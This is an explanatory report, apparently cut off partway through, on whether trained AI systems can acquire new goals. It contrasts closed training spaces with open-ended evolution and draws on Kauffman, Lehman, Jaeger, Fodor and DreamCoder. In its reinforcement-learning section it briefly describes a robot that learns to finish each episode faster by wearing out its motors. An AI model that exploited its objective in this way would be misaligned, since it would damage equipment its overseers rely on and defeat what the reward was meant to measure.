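# Can Learning Produce New Goals? Open and Closed Representational Spaces in Evolution and Machine Learning

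## The argument and the terms it depends on

In machine learning, a computer program acquires an ability from examples or from trial and error, instead of having a person write the ability out by hand. Most current systems, including language models, learn by training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until it does well on a measure its designers chose. Biological evolution also produces capable systems, but without designers. Many animals pursue goals, and some human goals, such as proving a theorem or restoring a steam engine, have no obvious counterpart in the conditions in which humans evolved.

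The argument is that a system trained on fixed data against a fixed score can acquire only goals that were already present in what its designers gave it, whereas evolution, in a world that its own products keep changing, can produce new ones. In the argument's terms, the first process has a closed representational space and the second an open one. A representational space is everything a system can represent with its current concepts and its ways of combining them. It is closed if it is fixed in advance and open if it can change while the process runs. Neither "closed" nor "open" has a settled use, and vague terms make the argument look stronger than it is.

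### Training, selection and goals

A model, in machine learning, is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. Take about the smallest possible case. The model predicts *y* as *w* times *x*, with *w* its only parameter, and the dataset holds two examples: when *x* is 1, *y* is 2, and when *x* is 2, *y* is 4. The dataset is fixed, which means that the examples do not change in response to anything the model does. The loss function is the score that training lowers. Here it can be the sum of the squared errors:

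L(*w*) = (2 − *w*)² + (4 − 2*w*)² = 5(*w* − 2)²

Gradient descent, the standard training method, computes the slope of the loss at the current *w*, which is 10(*w* − 2), and moves *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If *w* starts at 0 and each step is 0.05 times the slope, *w* goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2, where the loss is zero. Training a language model on text uses the same procedure with billions of parameters, and the loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the piece of text that came next.

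Even the tiny example shows what people mean by calling training closed. The model is a straight line through the origin, and no amount of data will make it curve. The data and the loss also determine where the descent ends. Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn (2018), in *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks*, derive a general version of this. If the loss adds up an error for each example and the model is flexible enough to fit anything, the best response to each input is a single output, even where the dataset contains several answers to that input. With squared error, that output is their average. A model that outputs probabilities can give weight to several answers, but it then converges on the distribution of answers in the data.

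Natural selection, by contrast, operates without a score that anyone wrote down. Organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Fitness is biologists' summary of which organisms leave descendants in particular surroundings, and those surroundings include other organisms. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of trees, whose high branches created a niche for giraffes. The paper is about robustness rather than goals, and tries to explain why evolved organisms cope with surprises that defeat trained systems, but the features it identifies matter here too. Evolution keeps generating variants, the variants change one another's conditions, and lineages that fail to persist drop out, with no set end to the process. The space of possible organisms is also wide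 enough for evolution to change how animals learn.

Changing conditions do not guarantee novelty, though. Male side-blotched lizards come in three throat colours, each associated with a mating strategy that beats one rival and loses to the other. The most common colour therefore keeps changing, but the population only cycles through the same three. Variation and selection are not enough on their own either. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) describes life on Earth as a single run of a single algorithm that has kept producing novelty for billions of years. The evolutionary algorithms people write for computers also use mutation and selection, but the paper points out that they typically run for a couple of days and either converge on a solution or get stuck.

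In this report, a goal is a represented state or standard that guides a system's choice of actions across different situations. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl has no goal because it doesn't represent the bottom. Mere habits don't count either, because they don't adapt to different situations. A rat has a goal if it finds another way to the food when someone blocks its usual passage, but not if it can only repeat the same turns. By this definition, the loss function is not a goal of the trained model. The training program uses the loss to adjust the model's parameters, and the model itself may contain no representation of it. Fitness is likewise not a goal of the rat. In both cases, what the resulting system aims at, if anything, is a separate question.

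### The argument in steps

With those terms in place, the argument has four premises.

1. Training picks one member of a fixed family of functions by its score on fixed data.
2. Nothing can appear in the result that the family, the data and the score do not determine.
3. A goal requires a representation of what the system aims at.
4. Evolution has no family, no body of experience and no score that is fixed in advance.

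The first three premises are supposed to show that a trained system's goals cannot go beyond what its designers supplied, and the fourth that evolution has no such limit.

Cao and Yang (2026) come close to this position in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, although their subject is innovation, not goals. They argue that present AI systems are usually given a conceptual vocabulary, a space of admissible solutions, and the criteria for judging success. They distinguish searching for a good solution within this frame from changing the frame itself. Their examples of changing the frame include the introduction of negative numbers and of entropy, which let people state and solve problems they previously could not write down.

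Premise 1 is true of the line-fitting example, and it fairly describes how developers produce a base model, meaning a language model that has been trained on text but not yet trained further. But developers can also set up gradient descent in ways that don't fit the premise. Guttenberg and colleagues blame the narrowness of neural networks mostly on the habits of a research community that rewards better performance on a fixed metric and a fixed task. Their best counterexample is the generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which a generator produces fake samples, such as images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Both learn by gradient descent, but each one's loss depends on the current state of the other, so the standard the generator has to meet keeps changing. Training can even circle around an equilibrium without settling on it.

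Premise 3 is harder to deny, but Cao and Yang give a reason to read it loosely. They note that a target need not be a fully specified state. When someone is trying to invent a concept, the target usually cannot be fully specified, because the representation that would express it does not exist yet. For example, a chemist may want to find whatever explains a set of strange readings. She has the concepts "explain" and "reading" but lacks the concept of the thing she will find. So she does represent her goal, as premise 3 requires, but she can describe its object only indirectly with her present concepts.

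Even if premise 4 is true, it only removes an obstacle. The lizards have no written score, yet they produce the same three colours again and again. Anyone who claims that evolution produces new goals still has to show how.

The eight cases that follow put pressure on different premises.

| Case | Premise | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Biological evolution | 4 | Could anyone list evolution's possibilities in advance? |
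| Program learners that add to their own concepts | 1 | Does the family stay fixed when the learner stores new concepts? |
| Evolved reward functions | 2 and 4 | Does evolution produce goals, or only the rewards under which animals learn them? |
| Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images | 2 | Do family, data and score settle what is inside a network, or only its output? |
| Systems that generate their own training environments | 1 | What remains fixed once the data change with the learner? |
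| Reinforcement learning on language models | 2 | Does learning from rewards add abilities, or bring out those of the base model? |
| Unintended goals from a fixed objective | 2 | Does the score settle which goal a system acquires? |
| Agents that choose their own goals | 3 | Do an agent's proposals go beyond the concepts it already has? |

### Determined is not the same as supplied

Premise 2 carries most of the weight, and in its strongest form it is a theorem. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, a preprint mostly from researchers at the company GaiaLogic, prove it with Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. Imagine a system with a fixed starting state and a fixed computable rule for getting from each state to the next, and let Hₙ be its history up to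 step *n*. Anyone can reproduce that history from the rule, the starting state and the number *n*, so

K(Hₙ) ≤ K(rule and starting state) + 2 log₂ *n* + a constant.

Suppose the system keeps producing real novelty, meaning that each step adds on average at least *c* bits that nobody could have computed from the earlier steps. Then K(Hₙ) must grow at least as fast as *cn*. Linear growth eventually overtakes logarithmic growth, so the two requirements contradict each other. If the rule and starting state take a million bits to describe and *c* is one bit, then after two million steps the history must contain at least two million bits, but the formula allows only about 1,000,042, ignoring the constant.

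The proof is sound, but it gives the argument about goals limited support. It concerns endless novelty, so it doesn't rule out one new goal, or even a thousand, in a system whose description is already enormous. It also doesn't separate training from evolution, since a computer simulation of evolving creatures with a fixed program and a fixed random seed is a closed system that the theorem covers. Hegelich and colleagues accept the general point. They count every individual physical agent as fixed in the relevant sense, and add that interaction alone doesn't exempt a finite group of such agents from the limit. They conclude that something has to change over time for novelty to continue, and one of their four candidates is the information that reaches the system from outside. A living lineage keeps receiving information from a changing planet, while a model that trains on a fixed dataset has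 all of its information supplied at the start. But this is a difference in the supply of experience, and developers can remove it by letting the data change.

Kolmogorov complexity is also a flawed yardstick because it assigns its highest values to random strings, so a long run of coin tosses counts as rich in information, and because it ignores computing time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) starts from the second problem. For an observer with unlimited computing power, whatever follows from the data is as good as known, so calculation adds no information. Actual learners have limited computing power, so the paper defines epiplexity, which measures how much structure such a learner can extract from data, leaving out whatever looks random to that learner. By this measure, computation can create information, the order of the data matters, and a model that learns to predict some data can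 end up containing a more complex program than the process that generated them.

The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but nobody would say that reading the page supplies a person with the ability to play well. The argument is weakest where it moves from "determined by" to "supplied by". It may be true that family, data and score determine a trained system's goals, although training usually begins from random parameters, so two runs on the same data can end in different places. But goals determined in this way could still surprise everyone involved. Premises 1 to 3 do not establish the stronger conclusion that designers must have put in each goal in some form that they or the system could have recognised.

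### Three things that can be closed

When someone calls a learning process closed, it helps to ask which part of it is fixed. There are three candidates:

- what the system can express, which covers both the vocabulary and the search space on Cao and Yang's list;
- what experience is available to it;
- what counts as success.

These do not always occur together. A program that learns a board game by playing against itself has a fixed network and fixed rules for winning, but its experience changes as its opponent improves. By contrast, DreamCoder, a system that learns to write short programs, adds reusable pieces to its own vocabulary, but, as Cao and Yang note, people supply both the range of tasks and the standard for judging solutions.

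Opening one of the three may also just move the closure up a level. Meta-learning seems to open experience, since it trains a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. Lehman and colleagues object that researchers still specify the distribution from which all the tasks come, and that nothing in the method prepares the system for a kind of task the researchers did not anticipate.

Success is the most awkward of the three to open. Cao and Yang distinguish two difficulties. In a drug trial, researchers know what success would be but have to wait years to observe it. With a new concept, the standard itself may be missing. The concept of entropy, for example, proved useful largely through theories and technologies that nobody could have described before having it. A fixed score can handle the first difficulty if there is time to wait for the result, but it cannot credit a concept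 for problems that the system cannot yet state.

Writers define open-endedness in different ways. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) collects several definitions. The one it adopts requires a process to keep producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. Another, modelled on evolution, emphasizes diversity and growing complexity. A third describes a continuing search through a vast and changing space with no explicit end goal. A process could meet the first definition with a vocabulary that never changes, just as people keep writing new books with a fixed alphabet.

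Something is expressible if some setting or program of the system would represent it, and reachable if the learning process would find that setting or program with the time and data it has. Suppose that a learner builds programs from ten primitives, the basic concepts or operations from which it makes everything else, and has time to try a billion programs, shortest first. A solution twelve steps long is expressible but out of reach, because there are more than a hundred billion shorter programs to try first. If the learner stores a six-step sequence from the solution as an eleventh primitive, the solution becomes seven steps long, and the learner will find it within about 21 million attempts. The new primitive is only an abbreviation, so it makes nothing new expressible. Cao and Yang call this effect feasibility extension. It is one of their two conditions for a worthwhile new primitive.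 The other is that the primitive should shorten the descriptions of a family of tasks by more, in total, than the length of its own definition. The training procedure also affects what a learner can reach. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) cites two methods that bring substantial improvements even without additional data: curriculum learning, which presents material in a structured order, and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Large neural networks can approximate an immense range of functions, so the question is more often whether training will reach a solution than whether the network could express it.

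### What makes a goal new

The question of whether a system has a new goal can mean several things, and the literature has no standard way to distinguish them. This report uses its own classification, based on three questions about any supposedly new goal.

A designer may have written the goal into a score or an instruction, another process (natural selection, or a program that makes up tasks) may have imposed it, or the system may have chosen it.

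A goal may use a concept the system already had, combine such concepts in a new way, or require a concept the system did not have.

A new goal can be final, meaning the system pursues it for its own sake, or instrumental, meaning the system pursues it as a means to something else. If a robot whose job is to fetch coffee starts looking for the key to a locked kitchen, it has a new instrumental goal but the same final goal.

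A toy example shows how much depends on the second question. A learner has three concepts, "red", "round" and "left", where "left" means lying to the learner's left. It can combine them with "and", "or" and "not", and it can aim to reach any object that fits the resulting description. Three yes-or-no concepts sort objects into 2³ = 8 kinds. Each description amounts to a choice of which kinds to accept, so there are 2⁸ = 256 different descriptions, including one that accepts everything and one that accepts nothing. One of the 256 gives the goal "reach the red round thing". The learner may never have pursued this goal before, and the person who supplied the concepts may never have thought of it. The goal is new in that sense, but it is a combination of concepts the learner already had.

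The learner cannot, however, express the goal "reach the heaviest thing" by recombining the concepts it already has. If a lead object and a cork object are both red, round and on the learner's left, they belong to the same one of the eight kinds, so each of the 256 descriptions either accepts both or rejects both. The learner needs a concept of weight and, because "heaviest" compares objects, a way of ranking them.

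Whether the learner could acquire these depends on the other two closures. If it only ever sees objects, and lead and cork look alike, its experience contains no information about weight. If it can also lift them, its experience includes that information, and it might form a concept of weight from the effort of lifting, provided that its machinery allows new primitives. An old argument in philosophy, which comes up again with program learners, holds that nobody can learn a truly basic concept. The measure of success also matters. If the score rewards only red things, a concept of weight doesn't improve it, so training does not favor keeping the concept.

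The remaining questions still need separate answers. A learner that has acquired a concept of weight might look for the heaviest object because only that object will hold a door open and let it through. The goal then contains a new concept and the learner set it for itself, but the goal is instrumental, and what the learner wants on the other side of the door may be exactly what its designer made it want.

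## Biological evolution: can its possibilities be listed in advance?

According to Premise 4 of the argument, evolution has no family of possible results, body of experience or score that is fixed in advance. The premise's most ambitious defenders, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and his co-authors, argue that nobody could list evolution's possibilities beforehand, even in principle, and conclude that no computer program can do what organisms do. Their argument about biology is much stronger than their argument about computers.

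### A lung that became a float

To predict a planet's path, a physicist first chooses the quantities that matter, such as position and momentum. The set of all possible values of those quantities is the phase space, and the physicist must define it before writing an equation for how the planet moves through it. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* that biologists cannot take this first step for evolution, because organisms keep producing new quantities that matter for natural selection, such as how well an animal hears or floats.

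Their main example is the swim bladder, a sac that lets a fish hover in the water. It evolved from a lung. On their account, water got into the lungs of some fish, leaving a sac of air and water whose ratio affected how the fish floated. At first this side effect did not affect survival, but in other surroundings it became useful, and selection could then shape the sac into a float. Biologists call such a feature a preadaptation. The bones of the middle ear have a similar history, since they began as part of a jaw.

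Once the swim bladder existed, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live only in swim bladders. Selection had favoured the bladder because it kept fish afloat, not because it would house worms, but no such worm could exist without it. Longo and colleagues say that the bladder "enables" the worm but does not cause it, since nothing about a bladder forces a worm to live there.

Longo and colleagues think no one can name every preadaptation that might arise in humans over the next three million years. The list would have to cover every environment in which humans might live and every feature of the body, alone or in combination, that might prove useful there. No one could tell when the list was complete.

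Physicists handle some spaces that grow. A gas, for example, may gain or lose particles. Each particle needs three numbers for its position and three for its momentum, so a gas of *n* particles has a phase space of 6*n* dimensions. Longo and colleagues reply that this growth is harmless, because the physicist knows exactly what an extra particle would be like and is only unsure how many there will be. The swim bladder, by contrast, added a dimension of a kind that nobody could have described. Longo and colleagues also deny that anyone could have a rule for how the kinds of dimension may change. Such a rule would define a larger space that contained them all.

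This is hard to dispute as a claim about forecasting. In seminar notes published by NECSI, a complexity research institute, Kauffman argues that people cannot assign probabilities to evolution's outcomes because they do not know what the possible outcomes are. Someone who tosses a coin, by contrast, knows both possible outcomes and is ignorant only of which will come up. He adds that Kolmogorov complexity is useless here for the same reason. That seems hasty, because the measure applies to one genome at a time and needs no list of the genomes that might have existed instead.

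### The same history in four letters

The evolution of the swim bladder can also be described in terms of DNA sequences. DNA has four letters, so there are 4ⁿ sequences of length *n*, and a very short program left running forever would print every sequence of every length, shortest first. Genomes can grow, but each added letter is one of the same four, so the program's output would include the genome of every fish with a swim bladder. So far as inheritance runs through DNA, then, the space of what evolution can express is closed.

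Evolution cannot reach most of the possibilities on the list. Cells build proteins from twenty kinds of amino acid, which allows about 10²⁶⁰ different proteins of 200 amino acids each. Longo and colleagues point out that the universe could not have made them all in its lifetime, even if every particle in it had been used for nothing else. A lineage's history therefore matters a great deal, because it determines where the lineage can go next. But this is a limit on what can be reached, and neural networks have it too. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, and no training run will visit more than a tiny fraction of them.

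Longo and colleagues reply that a printed sequence of letters doesn't show what the resulting body part is good for. That depends on the rest of the body and on the surroundings, and selection acts on what parts are good for. They do not claim that swim bladders break the laws of physics, and they accept physical explanations of how an existing heart works. They call their key notions "epistemic" and allow that biologists may propose a phase space locally wherever it helps. Longo and Montevil (2013), in *Extended criticality, phase spaces and enablement in biology*, describe continual change in the "pertinent" phase space. On this view, the set of descriptions that explain what selection is doing keeps changing, though the set of arrangements that matter could take may stay the same.

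That is a reasonable claim about biology, but using it to contrast evolution with machine learning requires describing both in the same way. A genome described by its letters belongs to a closed space, and so does a network described by its parameters. A fish described by what its parts are good for belongs to an open space, and a large network described that way may too, since it is far from obvious that anyone could have listed the uses of its parts in advance. Describing the fish by function and the network by its parameters will make evolution and training look deeply different whether or not they are.

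Even the functional space may be more predictable than the swim bladder suggests. Octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved camera-like eyes, which Longo and colleagues themselves mention as a sign that evolution is not simply random. Given how light behaves, a well-informed observer might have listed an eye with a lens in advance.

### From screwdrivers to algorithms

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, extend the argument about evolution to artificial intelligence. They rely on the concept of an affordance, a term from psychology for what the surroundings offer an agent, whether helpful or harmful. A step affords climbing, and a tool affords its uses. Their argument is roughly as follows.

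1. Nobody can list the uses of an object in advance.
2. Nobody can deduce one use of an object from another.
3. An algorithm can work only with the objects, properties and relations that its programmer defined, and with what follows from them.
4. So an algorithm cannot find a truly new use.
5. Organisms do find new uses.
6. So organisms do things that no algorithm can do.

A screwdriver can tighten screws, open paint cans, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. Roli and colleagues call the number of such uses indefinite, which need not mean infinite. Their example for the second step is an engine block, which can serve as a paperweight or crack a coconut on one of its corners. Holding down paper requires only weight, so someone who knows the block can do that has learned nothing about its corners.

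A theorem in computer science resembles the inference they want. If no program can list the members of a set, then no program can decide, for every candidate, whether it is a member. But the theorem applies only to exactly defined sets, and the claim that no program can list the members is strong and needs a proof. Alan Turing gave a proof of this kind in the 1930s, when he showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The uses of a screwdriver are not an exactly defined set. It is unclear, for example, whether opening a can with the handle is a different use from opening it with the blade. The examples show that no person can write a list today and know that it is complete. This is a fact about people's knowledge, and it leaves open what programs can compute. If the set were defined exactly and turned out to be finite, some program could list its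 members and decide membership by storing the full list, even if nobody knew which program that was.

A crow that needs a tool has to find only one use for a stick. Even if no algorithm can handle every use, one might still find a new use. Roli and colleagues confuse "all" with "any" again in their conclusion. They compare their result with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and grant that anyone can extend a formal model to include a behaviour it missed, but add that such extensions will never end. Suppose every model of an organism does leave out some behaviour. It doesn't follow that every model leaves out the same behaviour, and Roli and colleagues need that stronger claim to say that organisms do something no algorithm can do. They also cite the biologist Robert Rosen, who used category theory to argue that living organization has no largest model, but this too is only a claim that no single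 model is final.

Roli and colleagues' best defence is a thought experiment about a robot that has to open coconuts. Its only possible tool is an engine block that it uses as a paperweight. By moving at random, it may bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp. But it has no obvious way to determine that "hard and sharp" will help and "move to the left" will not. If success takes several such discoveries, none of which follows from the others, the robot gets no sign of progress until the coconut cracks. They conclude that it could succeed only by chance, after an unknown length of time.

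The difficulty is real, but it concerns reaching the solution, and evolution faces it too. No fish knew that water in the lung was a step towards a float, and mutations were no more directed towards that goal than the robot's random moves are towards its own. If relying on luck for an unknown length of time disqualifies the robot, it should also disqualify the lineage that produced the swim bladder. However, evolution had enormous numbers of fish and millions of years for lucky mutations to occur, and a half-changed lung may have been useful in itself.

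Roli and colleagues also appeal to artificial life, the attempt to make evolution happen inside a computer. In a simulation called Avida, digital organisms compete for resources and evolve ways to feed on new ones. Roli and colleagues object that the organisms can do this only because the programmers made those resources potential food. This is true, but sugar's chemistry likewise made it digestible before anything was alive to digest it. Stronger evidence for their view is that such simulations tend to get stuck at a certain level of complexity, though this doesn't settle whether algorithms can do what evolution does. Roli and colleagues take it as a sign that they cannot. Lehman and colleagues agree that nobody has solved the problem, but they observe that researchers have spent very little on artificial life compared with machine learning, and suspect that larger simulations might behave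 differently.

### What a learner needs instead of a list

The third step, that an algorithm needs everything defined beforehand, sounds most plausible for old-fashioned planning programs. Even there, Roli and colleagues accept that a planner could discover the coconut trick if it were given the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. They present this as a limitation, but general facts like these can cover many cases that nobody listed. Suppose a program stores ten properties for each of a thousand tools and a thousand targets, together with one rule for when a tool breaks a target. From these 20,000 facts and the rule, it can determine whether the tool breaks the target in each of a million pairs. A neural network trained on enough collisions could estimate the rule from examples, without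 being given the words "hard" and "sharp".

Roli and colleagues anticipate this objection. They concede that nobody explicitly writes down the concepts of a deep-learning system, but hold that the concepts are implicit in the algorithm, the variables that make up the data, and the evaluation function the designers chose. Like premise 2, this reply moves from saying that the concepts are determined by these things to saying that they are supplied by them. The format of the data does limit what a network can learn, as it did for the learner that could look at objects but never lift them. But the format limits the network's experience and the evaluation function limits what counts as success, and neither is a list of concepts.

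They say that when a chess program surprises its makers, the surprise reflects only the makers' ignorance, because the program deduced every move. This may well be so, but by that standard no result of an algorithm could ever count as new, which makes the claim that algorithms produce nothing new uninformative. They also say that an artificial agent's inputs entirely determine its outputs, with no contribution from the history of its internal organization. This is false for trained networks, whose outputs also depend on parameters that training has changed. Two networks of the same design but with different training will answer the same input differently.

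A learner can therefore generalise without a list, but it may not generalise sensibly to something really new. Lehman and colleagues make a more careful case on this point, using the idea of Knightian uncertainty. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks, to which people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty that nobody can measure. Lehman and colleagues imagine an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by cap size and thickness. It then meets an unfamiliar kind whose measurements fall among those it knows. The agent's network will still classify the mushroom as edible or deadly, because it classifies every input, but the sensible response is to leave a strange mushroom alone.

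They trace part of the problem to the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The usual formalism assumes that the world in which people use the agent is the same as the one in which it trained. It also divides experience into separate episodes, so a robot may learn to finish each run slightly faster by wearing out its motors, because the wear never carries over to the next run. And the quantity that the agent learns to maximise is the expected value of a discounted sum of rewards,

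G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward that arrives a thousand steps later than another counts for about 0.00004 as much, so a catastrophe at that distance hardly registers. Evolution has no such horizon. Trilobites flourished for more than 200 million years and still went extinct.

Lehman and colleagues use the zebra mussel as an example of what evolution can do. The mussel reached the North American Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s, and was soon outcompeting native species and clogging water pipes. They contrast it with a self-driving system that had trained only on American roads and then had to drive on British ones. This comparison somewhat overstates evolution's robustness, because people know about the zebra mussel because it thrived, while whatever died in the ballast tanks went unrecorded. Lehman and colleagues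 themselves explain that evolution copes with the unforeseen by trying many variants and losing most of them. The robustness therefore often belongs more to the process than to any one of its products.

Lehman and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Roli and colleagues. They say that they are not sceptical about machine intelligence, that the failures of current models keep changing, and that nothing in principle stops machine learning from producing varied solutions and letting later surprises eliminate those that fail. If so, the closed world comes from common assumptions that researchers could drop, not from algorithmic learning itself.

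### Goals that come from staying alive

Roli and colleagues argue that nothing matters to an algorithm, so it has no reason to notice one feature of an engine block over another. Jaeger's *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) gives the fullest account of why things do matter to an organism. A living cell manufactures itself. Its metabolism makes proteins and fats, which fold and assemble into working parts such as membranes. The membranes control what enters and leaves, which maintains the conditions that folding and metabolism require. Each part of the cycle depends on the others, and the cell must keep working to hold it together. Jaeger derives from this a first goal that nobody gave the cell, which is to stay alive. A program, by contrast, does no work to persist. Its owner can store it, erase it and reload it, and it runs as before.

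Jaeger also argues that someone searching for a solution must first decide which features of the situation are relevant, but this decision is itself a search, which needs its own decision about relevance, and so on without end. He thinks organisms escape this regress because their survival is at stake. His example is a bacterium, which has evolved mechanisms that distinguish nutrients from toxins. But if an inherited mechanism is enough to stop the regress, it is hard to see why one installed by an engineer would not be enough.

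In this report, a goal must be something the system represents, so staying alive does not by itself count as one. Jaeger says that natural agency requires no cognition or intention, and that the predictive "models" inside an organism need not be representations. A bacterium can therefore have a goal in his sense without having one in the sense used here. The difference matters because the argument under test is about represented goals, and the many steps from a self-maintaining cell to a person who wants to prove a theorem are mostly unexplained.

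Self-manufacture may also explain why an organism's goals are its own, but it does not explain how new goals arise. The goal it accounts for is staying alive, which every organism has had since the first cells. Jaeger himself attributes more particular aims, such as seeking sugar, to natural selection. He can fairly insist that natural selection is not a designer with purposes, but it is still a process outside the individual bacterium, which did not choose to seek sugar.

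Jaeger concedes that computers can simulate self-producing systems, and that some formal systems can rewrite the rules of their own program. He doubts that any simulation would be complete, and stresses that software does not build the hardware it runs on. He restated his position in July 2026 on the Brain Inspired podcast (*BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*). He said there that organisms make up their rules as they go along, so every model of one will eventually need extending. He also said that nobody can draw up a "laundry list" of what a neuron does, because its contribution depends on its context and history. In his view, only a thing that has to work to stay in existence can judge anything good or bad, and a machine's values come from outside. He agreed with the host that a machine that has to work to stay in existence is possible but very far off. It would need hardware that maintains and manufactures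 itself, and he knows of nobody who is seriously trying to build it.

This position is easier to defend than the one about screwdrivers, but it no longer supports the contrast between open and closed spaces. Jaeger cares about whether a system has to keep itself going, and a system can do that with or without a fixed loss. A robot that had to repair and refuel itself to go on existing would meet much of his condition even if it learned by gradient descent on a fixed loss, which is a fully closed form of training. A program whose data and standards changed without end would fail the condition if it ran on a server that people maintained for it.

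In the history of life, chemistry and the four letters of DNA fixed what evolution could express at the molecular level. The experience available to organisms was never fixed, because organisms kept altering one another's surroundings. Success is harder to classify, because lineages have always had to persist, but what they need in order to persist has changed as lungs, ears and parasites evolved. Most of these examples show new functions rather than new goals. A swim bladder is for floating, but a fish has floating as a goal only if it represents a depth and steers towards it. The clearest new goals belong to animals like the New Caledonian crow, which Roli and colleagues mention for its improvised tools. A crow that looks for a stick because it wants food has set itself a new instrumental goal, though it may have done so with concepts it already had, and the goal serves eating, which is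 not new. None of the examples contains a new final goal. The drives that evolution gave animals, and that can conflict with leaving descendants, are a better place to look for one.

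## Program learners that add to their own concepts

The toy learner could not aim for the heaviest object without a new concept, though a crow may not need one to look for a stick. Premise 1 of the argument implies that training can never supply a missing concept, since training only picks a function from a fixed family. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a more general version of this claim for more than thirty years, arguing that nobody can learn a concept that they could not already express.

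### Fodor's argument and the replies

Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, describe how Fodor's argument changed between 1975 and 2008. The argument starts from experiments in which people see objects that vary in shape, colour and size and have to work out what a made-up word applies to. Suppose "dax" means "small or red". On the usual account, a person thinks of hypotheses, such as "daxes are the round ones", and drops those that don't fit the examples. Fodor accepted this account because he knew of no other rational process that could lead from evidence to a concept. A blow to the head might also leave someone with a new concept, but he would not call that learning.

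Fodor's 1975 argument has two cases. If the new concept combines concepts the person already has, as "small or red" does, then the person could already express it, and the evidence only shows that this is what "dax" means. If it is not a combination of old concepts, the person needs a hypothesis that expresses it but has nothing from which to build one. Either way, learning adds nothing to what the person can express. Fodor made the same point in a debate between Noam Chomsky and Jean Piaget, published in 1980. Rule and Piantadosi compare the situation to programming in a language such as Python, where writing a new program never expands what the language can express. They note that the argument also covers neural networks, because training changes a network's weights but not the set of values those weights could take.

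In 1981 Fodor allowed that people might learn complex concepts, those built by combining other concepts. Such a concept might at first be available only for testing, and become available to memory and reasoning once the evidence had confirmed it. By 2008 he had rejected this possibility. To test whether daxes are the things that are small or red, he argued, a person must think of things as small or red, and anyone who can do that already has the concept.

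The 2008 version is the easiest to resist. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, describe a dancer who has missed a class and watches her classmates perform a Scottish country dance. Each time she watches, she corrects her idea of the sequence, until she is sure of everything except one step. When she spots that step, she puts the whole sequence together for the first time and already knows it is right, because she did all the testing before she had the concept. Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, grants that a hypothesis may have to come to mind before anyone can test it, but denies that the learner must already have had the ability to think of it. A beginner at darts can hit the bullseye by luck without having the ability to hit it. Many cognitive scientists believe that minds generate hypotheses by random sampling, and a learner can arrive at a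 hypothesis by luck in the same way.

The cognitive scientist Andrew Perfors similarly distinguishes the hypotheses a learner could form from those it has formed. He compares the learner to a typewriter, which can produce *The Tempest* given enough paper but does not contain a copy of the play. Fodor's argument shows that the learner must be able to form the hypothesis, not that it has already formed it.

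These replies defend the ordinary view that people learn complex concepts, but they do not refute the 1975 argument. The dancer could always have expressed the sequence in terms of steps she knew, just as the typewriter always had the letters for *The Tempest*. The psychologist Susan Carey thinks that children go beyond the system they start with, and her main example is counting. A child first learns "one, two, three, four" as a rhyme in which most of the words mean nothing to her. Over many months she learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three". Eventually she notices that moving one word along in the rhyme corresponds to adding one object to a set, and the rest of the number words acquire meanings together. Carey calls this bootstrapping. The blog post *fodor on concepts* (2013) gives the standard reply on Fodor's behalf, that induction requires a space of hypotheses. If the child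 came to believe that the next word means one more, she must already have been able to form that hypothesis.

Piantadosi, working with Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman, built a computer model of Carey's story that is consistent with this answer. They gave the learner the list of number words, some operations on small sets, and recursion, which lets a program call itself. With little data, the learner settled on programs that could handle only one, two or three objects, but as the data grew it switched to a recursive program that works for any number on the list. The learner could express all of these programs from the start. In later work, Piantadosi used a far smaller base of just two operations from combinatory logic, a branch of logic, because those two are enough to build any computation.

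Cao and Yang imagine a model with no mathematics in its training that sees five apples, seven chairs and three people, and they claim that no current system would form the concept of number by itself. They would not say that Piantadosi's counting model invents the concept, since it received the number words and the operations on sets.

In response to the 1975 argument, Rule and Piantadosi say that people probably have no expressive power left to gain. If the mind's basic operations can already express any computation, the fact that learning doesn't extend them is no objection to learning. But minds have limited time and memory, so building and storing complex concepts greatly affects what people can actually think.

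This seems right, and it helps show where Fodor's argument has force. None of the toy learner's 256 descriptions compared weights, and a language that weak really is closed. A general-purpose programming language can express a comparison of weights in a line or two, but a learner that never lifts anything would still have no weights to compare.

### How DreamCoder builds its library

DreamCoder shows how much a learner can improve without gaining any expressive power. In *DreamCoder*, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) give the system a few examples of each task, such as unsorted lists of numbers with their sorted versions, and it has to write a program that fits them. The system repeats a cycle of three phases, two of which the researchers compare to sleep.

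In the waking phase, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve its tasks. A neural network estimates from the examples which primitives are likely to help, and the system tries the most probable programs first.

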